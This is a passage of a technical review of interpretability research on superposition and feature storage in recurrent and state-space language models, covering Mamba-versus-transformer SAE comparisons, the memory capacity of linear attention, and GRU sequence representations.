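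The arrangements are also less common than one would expect from the best networks. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each kind in each of 12 settings and used simple criteria to check for the expected arrangement. Depending on the setting, 11–31% of linear networks had it, as did 21–54% of those with a ReLU readout and 8–31% of nonlinear ones. The researchers attribute the low shares partly to the difficulty of training networks with only two neurons. The criteria may also be too strict, since the one for ReLU readouts requires a spectral radius above 0.5, which excludes the network described above with a radius of 0.43.

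### Fewer features at longer delays

The experiments so far used one feature. To see how a network divides its state between features and ages, Sharma and colleagues gave five features of slightly different importance to nonlinear networks with two neurons. An input was absent 99% of the time.

| Delay | Features kept | Feature-age pairs held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
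| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

At a delay of 0, the five features form the pentagon of the static toy model. As the delay grows, the network keeps fewer features, but the number of feature-age pairs stays between four and six. Two dimensions therefore hold roughly the same number of directions at every delay, and each feature takes up more of them as the delay grows.

The network either keeps a feature for the whole delay or drops it altogether, because the loss depends only on the output at age *k*. Remembering a feature for two steps out of three does not reduce the loss and still causes interference. A task that also rewarded partial or approximate memories might produce a more gradual tradeoff.

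This is the clearest evidence in the study that time and the number of features compete for the same capacity. The features are known, they outnumber the dimensions when each feature is counted separately at each age, and the network has to recover them to reduce its loss. But the counts come from the best of 100 small networks, so they don't give a general rule for how many features a recurrent state can hold.

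### Wider networks

Sharma and colleagues then gave nonlinear networks ten features and a delay of 2. The best two-neuron network kept two features, and the best five-neuron network kept many more, with some interference. The best ten-neuron network kept all ten with almost no interference. Ten neurons would have been enough for ten features without memory, but here they held 30 feature-age pairs, so the superposition was due entirely to the delay.

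A larger test used 100 neurons and 75 features, again with a delay of 2, for a total of 225 pairs. In all 1,000 networks, the average reading of features that weren't due was negative, so the ReLU would remove most of these readings. The networks with the lowest loss also had positive average readings for due features. Others had negative ones, possibly because a ReLU blocks the training signal wherever its input is negative. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a little of the signal through, every network had a positive average for due features.

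These averages support the predicted arrangement but don't show that the networks could recall all 75 features. Even in the best networks, the average reading for due features was only around 0.06, while perfect recall would require 1. Summed over 75 features, that is equivalent to recalling four or five at full strength.

### From the delay task to trained sequence models

Sharma and colleagues argue that modern recurrent models will face the same pressure however wide they are, because the number of feature-age pairs grows with the length of the memory while the size of the state stays fixed. This is plausible when a model has to keep features separate by age. But a model can also discard information it doesn't need, as their own networks did, or combine several inputs into one summary.

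The spiral itself is unlikely to carry over to Mamba. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a positive factor, and repeating this can't rotate an input's direction by 90 degrees or more, so a rotation of 270 degrees is impossible. Mamba could also store the same word along different directions in two sentences, even after the same number of steps, because the factors depend on the words that followed it.

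All the tasks in the study are synthetic, with inputs that are independent over time and a delay that is usually fixed. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a random delay of up to 10 steps, with a cue marking when the network should start repeating its inputs. Many networks with two neurons then stored each feature along a single line instead of a spiral, so its vector only got shorter as the input aged. At high sparsity, a network with a ReLU readout arranged five features as a pentagon, as in the static toy model. Sharma and colleagues call these results preliminary because two neurons are too few to do the task well, but the results suggest that the spiral depends on a fixed delay.

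## Mamba's residual stream compared with a transformer's

Mamba has a residual stream like a transformer's, so researchers can train the same kind of SAE on both and check whether the latents respond to the same text. This compares the two architectures where they are most alike, since a transformer has no counterpart to Mamba's recurrent state.

### Matching latents across architectures

Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. Both models were trained on the same dataset, use the same tokenizer and have 768-dimensional residual streams, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer, giving 294,912 latents for Pythia and twice as many for Mamba.

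They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded the value of every latent on every token. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent whose values correlated most strongly with it. The correlation is 1 for two latents that always rise and fall in proportion, and about 0 for two independent latents, however often each is active.

Picking the best of so many candidates raises the score even if nothing matches. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random SAEs that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. They estimated that the average best correlation with random SAEs would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. With Mamba's real SAEs, the average was 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia latents had a match with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95.

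They also measured how high the score could reasonably get by comparing Pythia with a second, separately trained Pythia, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia with each other.

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Same Pythia, second set of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Twice as many latents per SAE | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
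| Computer code instead of web text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, two sets of SAEs on the same network fall 0.194 short of a perfect score. Using a second Pythia lowers the score by another 0.081, and using Mamba instead lowers it by only a further 0.044. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from the SAEs and from randomness in training, and changing the architecture adds little to it in every row.

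The 0.044 gap is only a rough estimate of the architecture's effect. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so the search had twice as many candidates, which may have made the gap look smaller. When Wang and colleagues searched in the other direction, matching Mamba's latents to Pythia's, the average was 0.74, slightly higher than between the two Pythias. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of layers with simple latents, which are easier to match.

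Single neurons matched much less closely. The average best correlation between Pythia's MLP neurons and Mamba's SiLU outputs was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline. The weaker match could mean that features don't line up with single units in one or both models, or that SiLU outputs aren't a good equivalent of MLP neurons.

Wang and colleagues also tested RWKV-169M, a recurrent language model that borrows parts of the transformer's design. Pythia's latents had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, and Mamba's averaged 0.71. In the other direction, RWKV's latents averaged only 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. RWKV may have features that the other models lack, or its SAEs may have found many latents that don't correspond to anything. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggested that SAE training might explain RWKV's lower scores. Comparing two RWKV models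 trained with different seeds would help decide between these explanations.

### Simple latents match best

The pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex latents usually have lower correlations, even when they seem to represent the same thing. In one pair with a lower correlation, the Pythia latent responds to particular kinds of intellectual works, and the Mamba latent responds to long words related to books, videos and events. Two such latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation.

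Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of latents and found that simpler latents had better matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. The ratings are imprecise, since they accounted for only 29% of the variation in human ratings of 64 latents. Latents whose best match was below 0.2 mostly had no recognizable meaning.

A low correlation can therefore mean that Mamba lacks a feature, that the feature is complex, or that the latent is noise, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They also warn that the models may differ in rare features that the SAEs miss.

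Heap and colleagues found similar single-token latents in transformers with random weights, so the strong matches may not reflect anything the models learned. Wang and colleagues' random baseline can't rule this out, because it replaces the SAE but keeps the trained language models. Repeating the search on an untrained Mamba would show how much of the 0.681 comes from the text alone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how much such controls can matter. Roy, Misra and colleagues trained SAEs on a six-layer Mamba that processes daily stock-market data. In an earlier version of the work, the latents identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines precision and recall).

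However, the researchers had trained Mamba to predict those same market labels as an extra task, and three of its inputs overlapped with the data that defined the labels. After they corrected both problems, the F1 score fell to 0.398. SAEs on an untrained Mamba scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435. The earlier version had also reported that Mamba had 67% more features than a comparable transformer, but Roy and colleagues say this finding did not hold up under the controls either.

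### Writing one token late

Two models can represent similar features but compute with them differently. Wang and colleagues examined how Mamba completes a repeated pair of tokens. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a language model should predict "Lovelace".

Transformers typically use two attention heads to complete a repeated phrase such as "Ada Lovelace". The first adds information about "Ada" to the vector for "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, the second head attends to a token that followed "Ada" before and raises that token's probability.

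Wang and colleagues used path patching to find Mamba's method. They ran the model on a text with one token of the pair changed, copied selected activations from that run into a run on the original text, and let the change affect the output only along chosen paths. They used random token pairs, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences of the first token.

1. **Which layer stores the pair?** Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the first token reappeared lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points. (These scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities.) No other layer lowered it by more than about 2.
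2. **When does the layer store it?** Replacing what layer 17 writes at the pair's second token had almost no effect. Replacing what it writes one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 points.
3. **How do the two tokens come together?** Replacing either token's vector before it entered the layer's short convolution lowered the score by 8 to 15 points. The convolution therefore combines both tokens before the layer writes them to the state.

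In the example, Mamba stores "Ada Lovelace" while it processes the token after "Lovelace". It could have done so at "Lovelace", because the convolution already covers both tokens there. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a second task, where the model has to identify which of two people receives an object. The researchers don't know what causes the delay.

Both architectures link a token to the one before it and use the link when the earlier token reappears. This similarity is good evidence that the two can learn the same algorithm, although Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only qualitatively. Because of the delay, researchers could miss a token's information if they searched the recurrent state only when Mamba reads that token.

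### What an overlap of 0.35 means

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report much stronger agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They conclude that 99.98% of the latents they found in Mamba align with a latent in a transformer. They compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, using one SAE on the middle of each model, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

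They recorded only whether each latent was active on each of 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, not how strongly. For every pair of latents, they calculated the Jaccard overlap:

J = number of tokens on which both are active ÷ number of tokens on which at least one is active

The overlap J is 1 if two latents are always active together and 0 if they never are. Nagaraj and colleagues call a Mamba latent aligned if its best match in Pythia has an overlap above 0.35. Of the 12,288 latents, 12,285 met this threshold, but the highest overlap was only 0.41. They chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores and acknowledge that they had no baseline for the overlap expected by chance.

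The chance level depends on how often the latents are active. Suppose two latents are independent and each is active on a share *p* of tokens. Both are active on p² of tokens, and at least one is active on 2p − p², so the expected overlap is

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of tokens on which each latent is active | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
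| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

If the latents are active on 1% of tokens, an overlap of 0.35 is far above chance and means that each pair shares about half of its activations. If they are active on 52% of tokens, two unrelated latents would reach 0.35 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the latents are active, so we can't tell whether an overlap of 0.35 is above chance.

Choosing the best match makes the problem worse. If even one Pythia latent is active on every token, its overlap with any Mamba latent equals the share of tokens that activate the Mamba latent. Every Mamba latent active on more than 35% of tokens would then count as aligned, whatever it represents.

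The scores in this study are also suspiciously close together, with almost all between 0.35 and 0.41 and none higher. Sparse latents for single tokens should overlap almost completely, because both models receive the same tokens, and Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches. One possible explanation for the low, narrow range is that many latents in at least one of the dictionaries are active on a large share of tokens.

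Nagaraj and colleagues propose measuring random pairs of latents in future work. This would underestimate the chance level, because each reported score is the best of 32,768. A better control would shift one model's recorded activations by several thousand tokens and repeat the whole search. Each latent would still be active just as often, and any remaining overlap would not come from shared features.

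### One polysemantic latent

Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the three Mamba latents that did not pass the threshold. They describe two as each having one clear meaning. One responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and the other to the slashes in web addresses.

The third responds to several unrelated things, including slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time of day in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory pushes unrelated patterns like these into shared units, but this pair is the only evidence for it.

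The difference in dictionary size is a simpler explanation. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that an SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together, and the Mamba SAE had fewer than half as many latents as the Pythia SAE. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely, because the merged items all involve formatting or boundaries in the text. But an SAE with too few latents might merge rare formatting features too. Training a larger SAE on Mamba and a smaller one on Pythia would test this.

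The hypothesis also concerns Mamba's recurrent state, where memory is limited, but the SAE was trained on the residual stream. Mamba's residual stream has a separate vector for every token, as Pythia's does, and its vectors are wider, with 768 dimensions compared with Pythia-70m's 512. A shortage of space in the recurrent state could still affect what reaches the residual stream, but testing that would require measuring both.

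### Shared features and shared superposition

Even a perfect match between latents would not show that two models hold their features in superposition. Suppose two networks represent the same four features, and no input contains more than one of them. The first network has four dimensions, one for each feature. The second has two dimensions and represents the features with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An ideal SAE recovers all four features from both networks, so every latent has a correlation and a Jaccard overlap of 1 with its counterpart, even though only the second network holds its features in superposition.

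The opposite can also happen. Two networks could each pack four features into two dimensions and have no features in common.

Comparing raw activation vectors instead of latents doesn't solve the problem, because it mixes differences in which features the networks have with differences in how they arrange them. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Liu and colleagues of several common measures of similarity between networks' activations. Under these measures, two networks with identical features can look less similar than two that share only some of them, if the first two arrange their features differently. Matching latents avoids this error by ignoring the arrangement, but a comparison of superposition has to include it.

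Wang and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence of superposition. If more than 25% of Pythia latents have a match above 0.95, an average Pythia layer has over 6,100 such latents, about eight times its number of dimensions. An SAE can read each of these latents from the layer, and each has a close counterpart in a separately trained network.

But most of these latents probably represent single tokens, and any language model has to represent its tokens in fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Since each position holds only one token, this is a weak form of superposition, like that of a classifier with more classes than dimensions. It is little evidence about the more complex features that the two models learn.

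Counting the matched latents that don't depend on a single token would be more informative. Finding more than 768 of them in one layer would be much better evidence of superposition, provided they weren't just combinations or narrower versions of one another. Researchers would also have to edit individual latents and check the effect on the output, since the path-patching experiments replaced whole vectors and states.

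Testing whether the two models pack their features in the same way requires comparing feature directions. Researchers could take two well-matched pairs of latents, such as one pair for cats and one for dogs, and measure the angle between the cat and dog directions in each model. Similar angles across many such comparisons would suggest a similar arrangement. Training settings can also change how features are arranged, so the same measurement on two separately trained Pythias would show how much difference to expect when the architecture is the same.

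## The recurrent state of state-space and linear-attention models

Mamba's residual stream has a separate vector for every token, but the information it carries forward from earlier tokens has to fit in its recurrent state. In many newer models, including Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet, each layer has several parallel heads, and each head has a matrix as its state. The hybrid Qwen3.5 language models combine Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes the matrix state as a memory of key-value pairs.

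### A memory made of products

For each token, a head computes a key k, a value v and a query q. In the simplest version, linear attention, it adds the product of the key and the value to its state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Here kvᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is kᵢvⱼ. To read the state, the head multiplies it by the query:

Sₜᵀq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + …

Each stored value contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches the query. For example, after "Ada Lovelace" appears, a head could store a value for "Lovelace" under a key for "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a query equal to that key retrieves the value.

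Retrieval is exact if the keys have length one and are perpendicular, but 128 dimensions can hold only 128 perpendicular keys. Storing more pairs must cause interference, which Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions". In an experiment from *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), linear attention with 64-dimensional keys started to make errors at about 60 pairs.

### How much noise a head can tolerate

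Two random keys of length one in 128 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√128, or 0.09, which may be positive or negative. Suppose a head has stored 1,000 equally strong pairs and the query matches one key exactly. The correct value has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.09. Because the other values point in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of their number:

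0.09 × √999 ≈ 2.8

The noise is therefore about 2.8 times as large as the signal. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) derives the same result in squared form.

The head may still retrieve the right token, because the noise is spread over all the dimensions of the value. If values also have 128 dimensions, the noise along any one token's direction is typically only about 2.8/√128, or 0.25. The correct token then scores about 1 and the wrong ones about 0, each with a typical error of 0.25. But among a thousand wrong tokens, the highest score will often be close to 1.

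Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, turn this argument into a formula for a simplified, linear Mamba. The probability of recalling one of M pairs is about

Φ(√(ND/(M + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where N is the number of key dimensions, D the number of value dimensions, V the vocabulary size and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 128 dimensions for each and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 54% for 1,000 pairs and 92% for 500. The accuracy of trained models followed it closely.

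Capacity "depends sharply on how retrieval is defined" (*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, 2026). In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) counted correctly retrieved tokens. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the state could hold about one pair per 32 entries, and accuracy declined smoothly as they added pairs. They also trained a single layer on recall alone, with a state as large as those in their 340-million-parameter language models. It retrieved 3,018 of 4,096 pairs with linear attention and 3,442 with DeltaNet, which has a better rule for writing to the state.

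Real keys aren't random, and similar tokens may have similar keys. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) therefore separates the error that a larger memory can reduce from the error due to the geometry of the representations.

### Forgetting and correcting

Mamba-2 reduces interference with a forget gate, which multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write. As with Frady and colleagues' random codes, this also weakens old pairs that are still needed. If α is always 0.99, the noise levels off at about 0.6 times the strength of the newest pair and 1.7 times the strength of a pair from 100 tokens ago.

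DeltaNet instead uses the delta rule. It reads what the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference from the new value. Suppose we store the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 2 under (0.6, 0.8):

| | State | Reading for the first key | Reading for the second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | | 5 | 2 |
| Linear attention | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2 | 5 |
| Delta rule | (4.4, −0.8) | 4.4 | 2 |

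After the first write, the state already returns 3 for the second key, so the delta rule subtracts 1 instead of adding 2. The state then returns the exact value for the second key and an only slightly wrong value for the first.

Gated DeltaNet combines the two methods:

Sₜ = α(I − βkkᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β controls how strongly the head writes. Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding an item hidden in a long text. DeltaNet found a pass-key in 98.8% of texts of 8,000 tokens, compared with 30.4% for Mamba-2. On a harder task, finding a number in texts of 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet managed only 18.6% and Mamba-2 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet scored above 90% on both. The delta rule protects individual pairs, while the gate can clear out irrelevant text quickly.

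*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing and reports further gains at the same state size, both in purely recurrent models and in hybrids with attention. However, *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that such rules only manage the state better, and its size still sets a limit. Models may also fail to learn when to forget. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) argues that Mamba-2 doesn't forget properly when its state is too large.

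### When capacity isn't the problem

A model can fail to recall something because of how it was trained, even if its state isn't full. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in their training text completed a rare pair of tokens that had appeared earlier, so ordinary training provides only a weak signal for learning recall. Giving recall more weight during training improved it without a larger state.

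Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a name followed by a phone book. Because the name came first, the models needed to store only that person's number rather than the whole book, but they still often failed. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

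They then ran each text with and without the mark and recorded the gates that control how strongly the model writes each token to its state. Copying the gates for about ten tokens of the phone number from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Copying them from the unmarked run into the marked one lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. The state therefore had enough room for the number, but without the mark the model didn't write it strongly enough. Information about which entry mattered took nearly ten layers to become readable in the residual stream, and several more to affect the gates.

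This intervention is good evidence about how Mamba-2 controls its memory. But the researchers changed how strongly the model wrote whole tokens to its state, so the intervention doesn't identify features there.

### Stored items and features

The noise calculation also concerns stored items rather than features. An item is what the model wrote at one token, whereas a feature is a property that many items can share. Suppose every key is one of 100 perpendicular vectors, and so is every value. After 1,000 tokens, the state contains many different values under the same key, and they interfere when the head reads them, even though no two key features overlap and no two value features overlap.

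Koren and colleagues provide the best evidence of overlapping features in a recurrent state, although their task is artificial. Their model reads a list such as "A 6 B 3" and must then give the value paired with A. If we treat each possible pair as a feature, 512 keys and 512 values give 262,144 features. For lists of 16 pairs, the formula predicts almost perfect recall from a 64 × 64 table, which has 4,096 entries.

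Koren and colleagues took a trained model's state, which looked random, and multiplied it by the model's own input and output weights. This recovered an approximate table of which keys went with which values. The model had compressed the table by using nearly perpendicular directions for its tokens.

Combinations of features usually don't count toward the second test, but these pairs do because the model needs them to answer correctly, since "A 6 B 3" and "A 3 B 6" contain the same symbols but require different answers. The known pairs therefore pass the second and third tests, at least when a readout only has to choose one answer at a time. Koren and colleagues didn't edit individual pairs, so it is unknown whether the pairs pass the fourth test. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, they measured only recall accuracy, which fell as the number of facts grew.

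*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports "mild superposition" in Mamba, but the finding appears to be based on layer activations rather than the matrix state.

### A dictionary for what the model writes

An ordinary SAE can reconstruct a matrix state by treating it as one long list of numbers, but its latents need not have the form kvᵀ. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives each latent that form. WriteSAE, a single-author preprint, appears to be the only work so far to learn a sparse dictionary for this kind of state. Its main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, where each head has a 128 × 128 state:

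1. Young recorded a head's states on 5,000 web texts and trained a TopK SAE to reconstruct them from 32 latents at a time. Each latent's direction is the product of two vectors of length 128.
2. At a position with an active latent, Young removed the product the model had just written and inserted the strongest latent, scaled by its value.
3. The model continued from the edited state, and Young measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from those of the unedited model.
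4. For comparison, Young repeated the test with nothing in place of the model's write, and with a random product scaled by the same value.

Inserting the latent changed the output less than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, pooled from one head in each of three layers. At 89.5% of positions, the latent changed the output least, deletion changed it more and the random product changed it most.

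Replacing the model's write with the latent often left much of the damage caused by deleting the write. The latent reduced the median change in the output (measured by KL divergence) from 1.09 to 0.40 in layer 9, but only from 2.82 to 2.07 in layer 1. Even latents that did not resemble the model's write, with a typical cosine similarity below zero, did better than deletion at 91.5% of positions. The test therefore shows that the latents are useful replacements, but not that they identify what the model stored.

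The matrix shape made little difference in this model. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the same states and took the single product closest to that SAE's reconstruction. This replacement beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Young also derived a formula for how adding a latent to the state changes a token's score later on:

change in score ≈ G × (key part · query) × (value part · token's output direction)

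G is the share of the edit that remains after the forget gates act. Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in the measured changes and says it has no fitted parameters. But in the appendix, Young fits G to the data with a separate scale for each combination of text, latent and token, which would leave the formula very little to predict.

A stricter test used the model's output weights to choose a direction that should raise a given token's score, then wrote it to the state at one position. The change in score had the predicted sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predictions of its size were slightly less accurate than guessing the average change each time.

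Young also made stronger edits, writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions and at three times the strength of the model's own write. Tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Tokens it had ranked far lower never appeared. These edits show that changing the state can steer the model's output, but they aren't evidence that the dictionary found features, because the directions came from the model's weights.

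### Where the replacements fail

The replacement test gave very different results in other models:

| Model | Positions tested | Latent beat deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

The last three results are no better than chance. DeltaNet's failure is the most surprising, because its few best-aligned latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.997 with the model's writes. Young attributes the failure to DeltaNet's lack of a forget gate, which means its state reflects everything it has written rather than the latest token. Young suggests that in the larger Qwen model, learning to reconstruct the whole state no longer produces latents that can replace a single write.

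The success in Mamba-2 was also limited, as the formula for output changes failed and edits did not change which tokens the model generated in 3,600 trials. Young also describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal and uses latents of that form, but Yang and colleagues and *GHOST* (2026) describe it as a product of two vectors, as in Gated DeltaNet.

Even in Qwen3.5-0.8B, fewer than 1% of latents had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) when Young retrained the SAE with a different seed. The numbers of latents that did and didn't resemble the model's writes stayed about the same, but the latents themselves changed.

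WriteSAE passes only the fourth of the four tests, and only partly. Its edits had predictable effects in one small model, though the direction of the effects was more predictable than their size. It doesn't examine whether single entries of the state are polysemantic, or whether the model's own feature directions overlap.

It also doesn't find more features than dimensions. The state has 16,384 entries, while each SAE had 2,048 latents, only 316 of which were active on held-out text in the main head. The states may use far fewer than 16,384 dimensions, since Young estimates the effective rank of their variation at about 70. But effective rank gives little weight to directions with little variation, and most of the latents change with the seed, so 316 isn't a reliable count of features. A better test would use a dictionary whose latents recur across seeds, then compare their number with the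 number of dimensions needed to reconstruct the state equally well without a sparse dictionary.

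## Features that are not overlapping directions

Most of the studies so far assumed that each feature has its own direction and looked for those directions with a dictionary larger than the layer. But in a few trained networks, a single direction doesn't capture a feature. In others, researchers could read the features they were interested in without a large dictionary.

Some of these results are compatible with superposition. A network whose features each take up several dimensions can still hold more of them than would fit without overlap, and a network with few features can represent them without overlap. Only one result below clearly contradicts the standard account for the networks tested. In that case, small recurrent networks record the order of a sequence through the magnitude of each item's representation.

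### Storing a sequence by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read one to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state as follows:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ∘ uₜ

The gate zₜ sets how much of the new content, the vector uₜ, the network writes to each entry of the state. While repeating a sequence, the network receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

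In GRUs with 48 or 64 dimensions, Csordás and colleagues found evidence that a symbol keeps the same direction at every position in the sequence, and that the magnitude of its vector encodes that position. They had first expected each position to have its own directions. They call what they found an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one symbol to reach the next.

They also built a simplified version in which each symbol is 0.4 times as large as the one before it. Suppose A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A is then

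1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The network can recover the sequence in three steps:

1. The first entry is the largest, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.16, 0.4).
2. The second entry is now the largest, so it outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4), leaving (0.16, 0).
3. Only A remains.

This works because each symbol outweighs all the later ones combined. But the value 1.16 mixes the first and third symbols, so no direction represents the third symbol alone. An SAE with one latent for A would give it a value of 1.16, which doesn't show directly that A occurs twice.

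### Editing the stored sequence

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by trying to change symbols in the state of a trained GRU. To test the first, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the values in one position's dimensions with those from another sequence's state. To test the second, they did the same for pairs of neighboring symbols. To test the third, they subtracted the old symbol's learned vector from the new symbol's, scaled the difference according to position, and added it to the state. In the example above, changing B to A means adding 0.4 × (1, −1), which gives (1.56, 0) and decodes as A, A, A.

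The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate dimensions for each neighboring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference between symbols | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Without the exponential scaling, the third edit succeeded only 21% of the time, so the scaling matters. However, the full version also worked in large GRUs that store each position in separate dimensions, which means its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation.

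The failure of the first two edits in small GRUs doesn't show it either. Both edits require different positions or pairs to use different dimensions, and ordinary superposition would violate that requirement too. The third edit adds a fixed vector for each combination of symbol and position, as in the standard account. The edit can scale every entry of the state differently, so the vectors for one symbol at two positions needn't be parallel. A defender of superposition could argue that the small GRUs hold 270 symbol-position pairs along ordinary overlapping directions.

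A control experiment by Csordás and colleagues weakens this reply. They trained GRUs that didn't receive their own output as input. With 64 dimensions, these GRUs also solved the task, and a linear probe could read the whole sequence from their state 89% of the time. On the original GRUs of the same size, a linear probe succeeded 1% of the time, a small nonlinear network 4%, and a probe that removed one symbol after another 97%. So 64 dimensions were enough for a code that could be read all at once, but the original GRUs learned one that had to be read in order. Their gates also closed gradually and together, as expected under the onion explanation.

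For GRUs with 48 or 64 dimensions, this is good evidence against the claim that a simple, fixed readout can recover each feature from its own direction. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, whether it also refutes superposition depends on which decoders are allowed. If these include decoders that remove symbols one at a time, the onion representation is an extreme form of superposition in which several features lie along nearly the same line.

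The control GRUs also show more ordinary superposition. In the GRUs with 128 dimensions, each position had its own dimensions, and editing them worked every time. Dividing 128 dimensions among nine positions leaves at most about 14 each on average, yet each position has to distinguish 30 symbols. The readout only has to choose one symbol per position, as in a classifier with more classes than dimensions.

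It is unclear how common onion representations are. They suit tasks in which a network recalls items in order, but not tasks in which it must recall an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated recurrent networks use them and think transformers and state-space models could, but tested only GRUs. In Sharma and colleagues' random-delay task, the networks that stored each feature along a single line used a related code.

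### Features that take up several dimensions

A feature can also need more than one direction because it varies in several ways, as InceptionV1's curve features may. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces an SAE's single directions with blocks of directions. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, and its coordinates describe how the feature varies. For a curve block, the length of the coordinate vector could indicate how strongly a curve is present, and its direction the curve's angle. The activation vector is still a sum of contributions from a few active blocks in a large dictionary.

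A feature can need more dimensions than the number of ways it varies. A point on a helix can move only forward or backward along the curve, but describing the helix takes three coordinates. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), one block with three coordinates reconstructs a helix that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits into many short pieces.

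Fel and colleagues first tested blocks on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of each shape's variance on average, compared with 53% for the best-matching SAE latent. This result is only weak evidence about real networks, because the data followed the block model. The scoring also favored blocks, since one latent can only reconstruct variation along a line.

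### Counting bits

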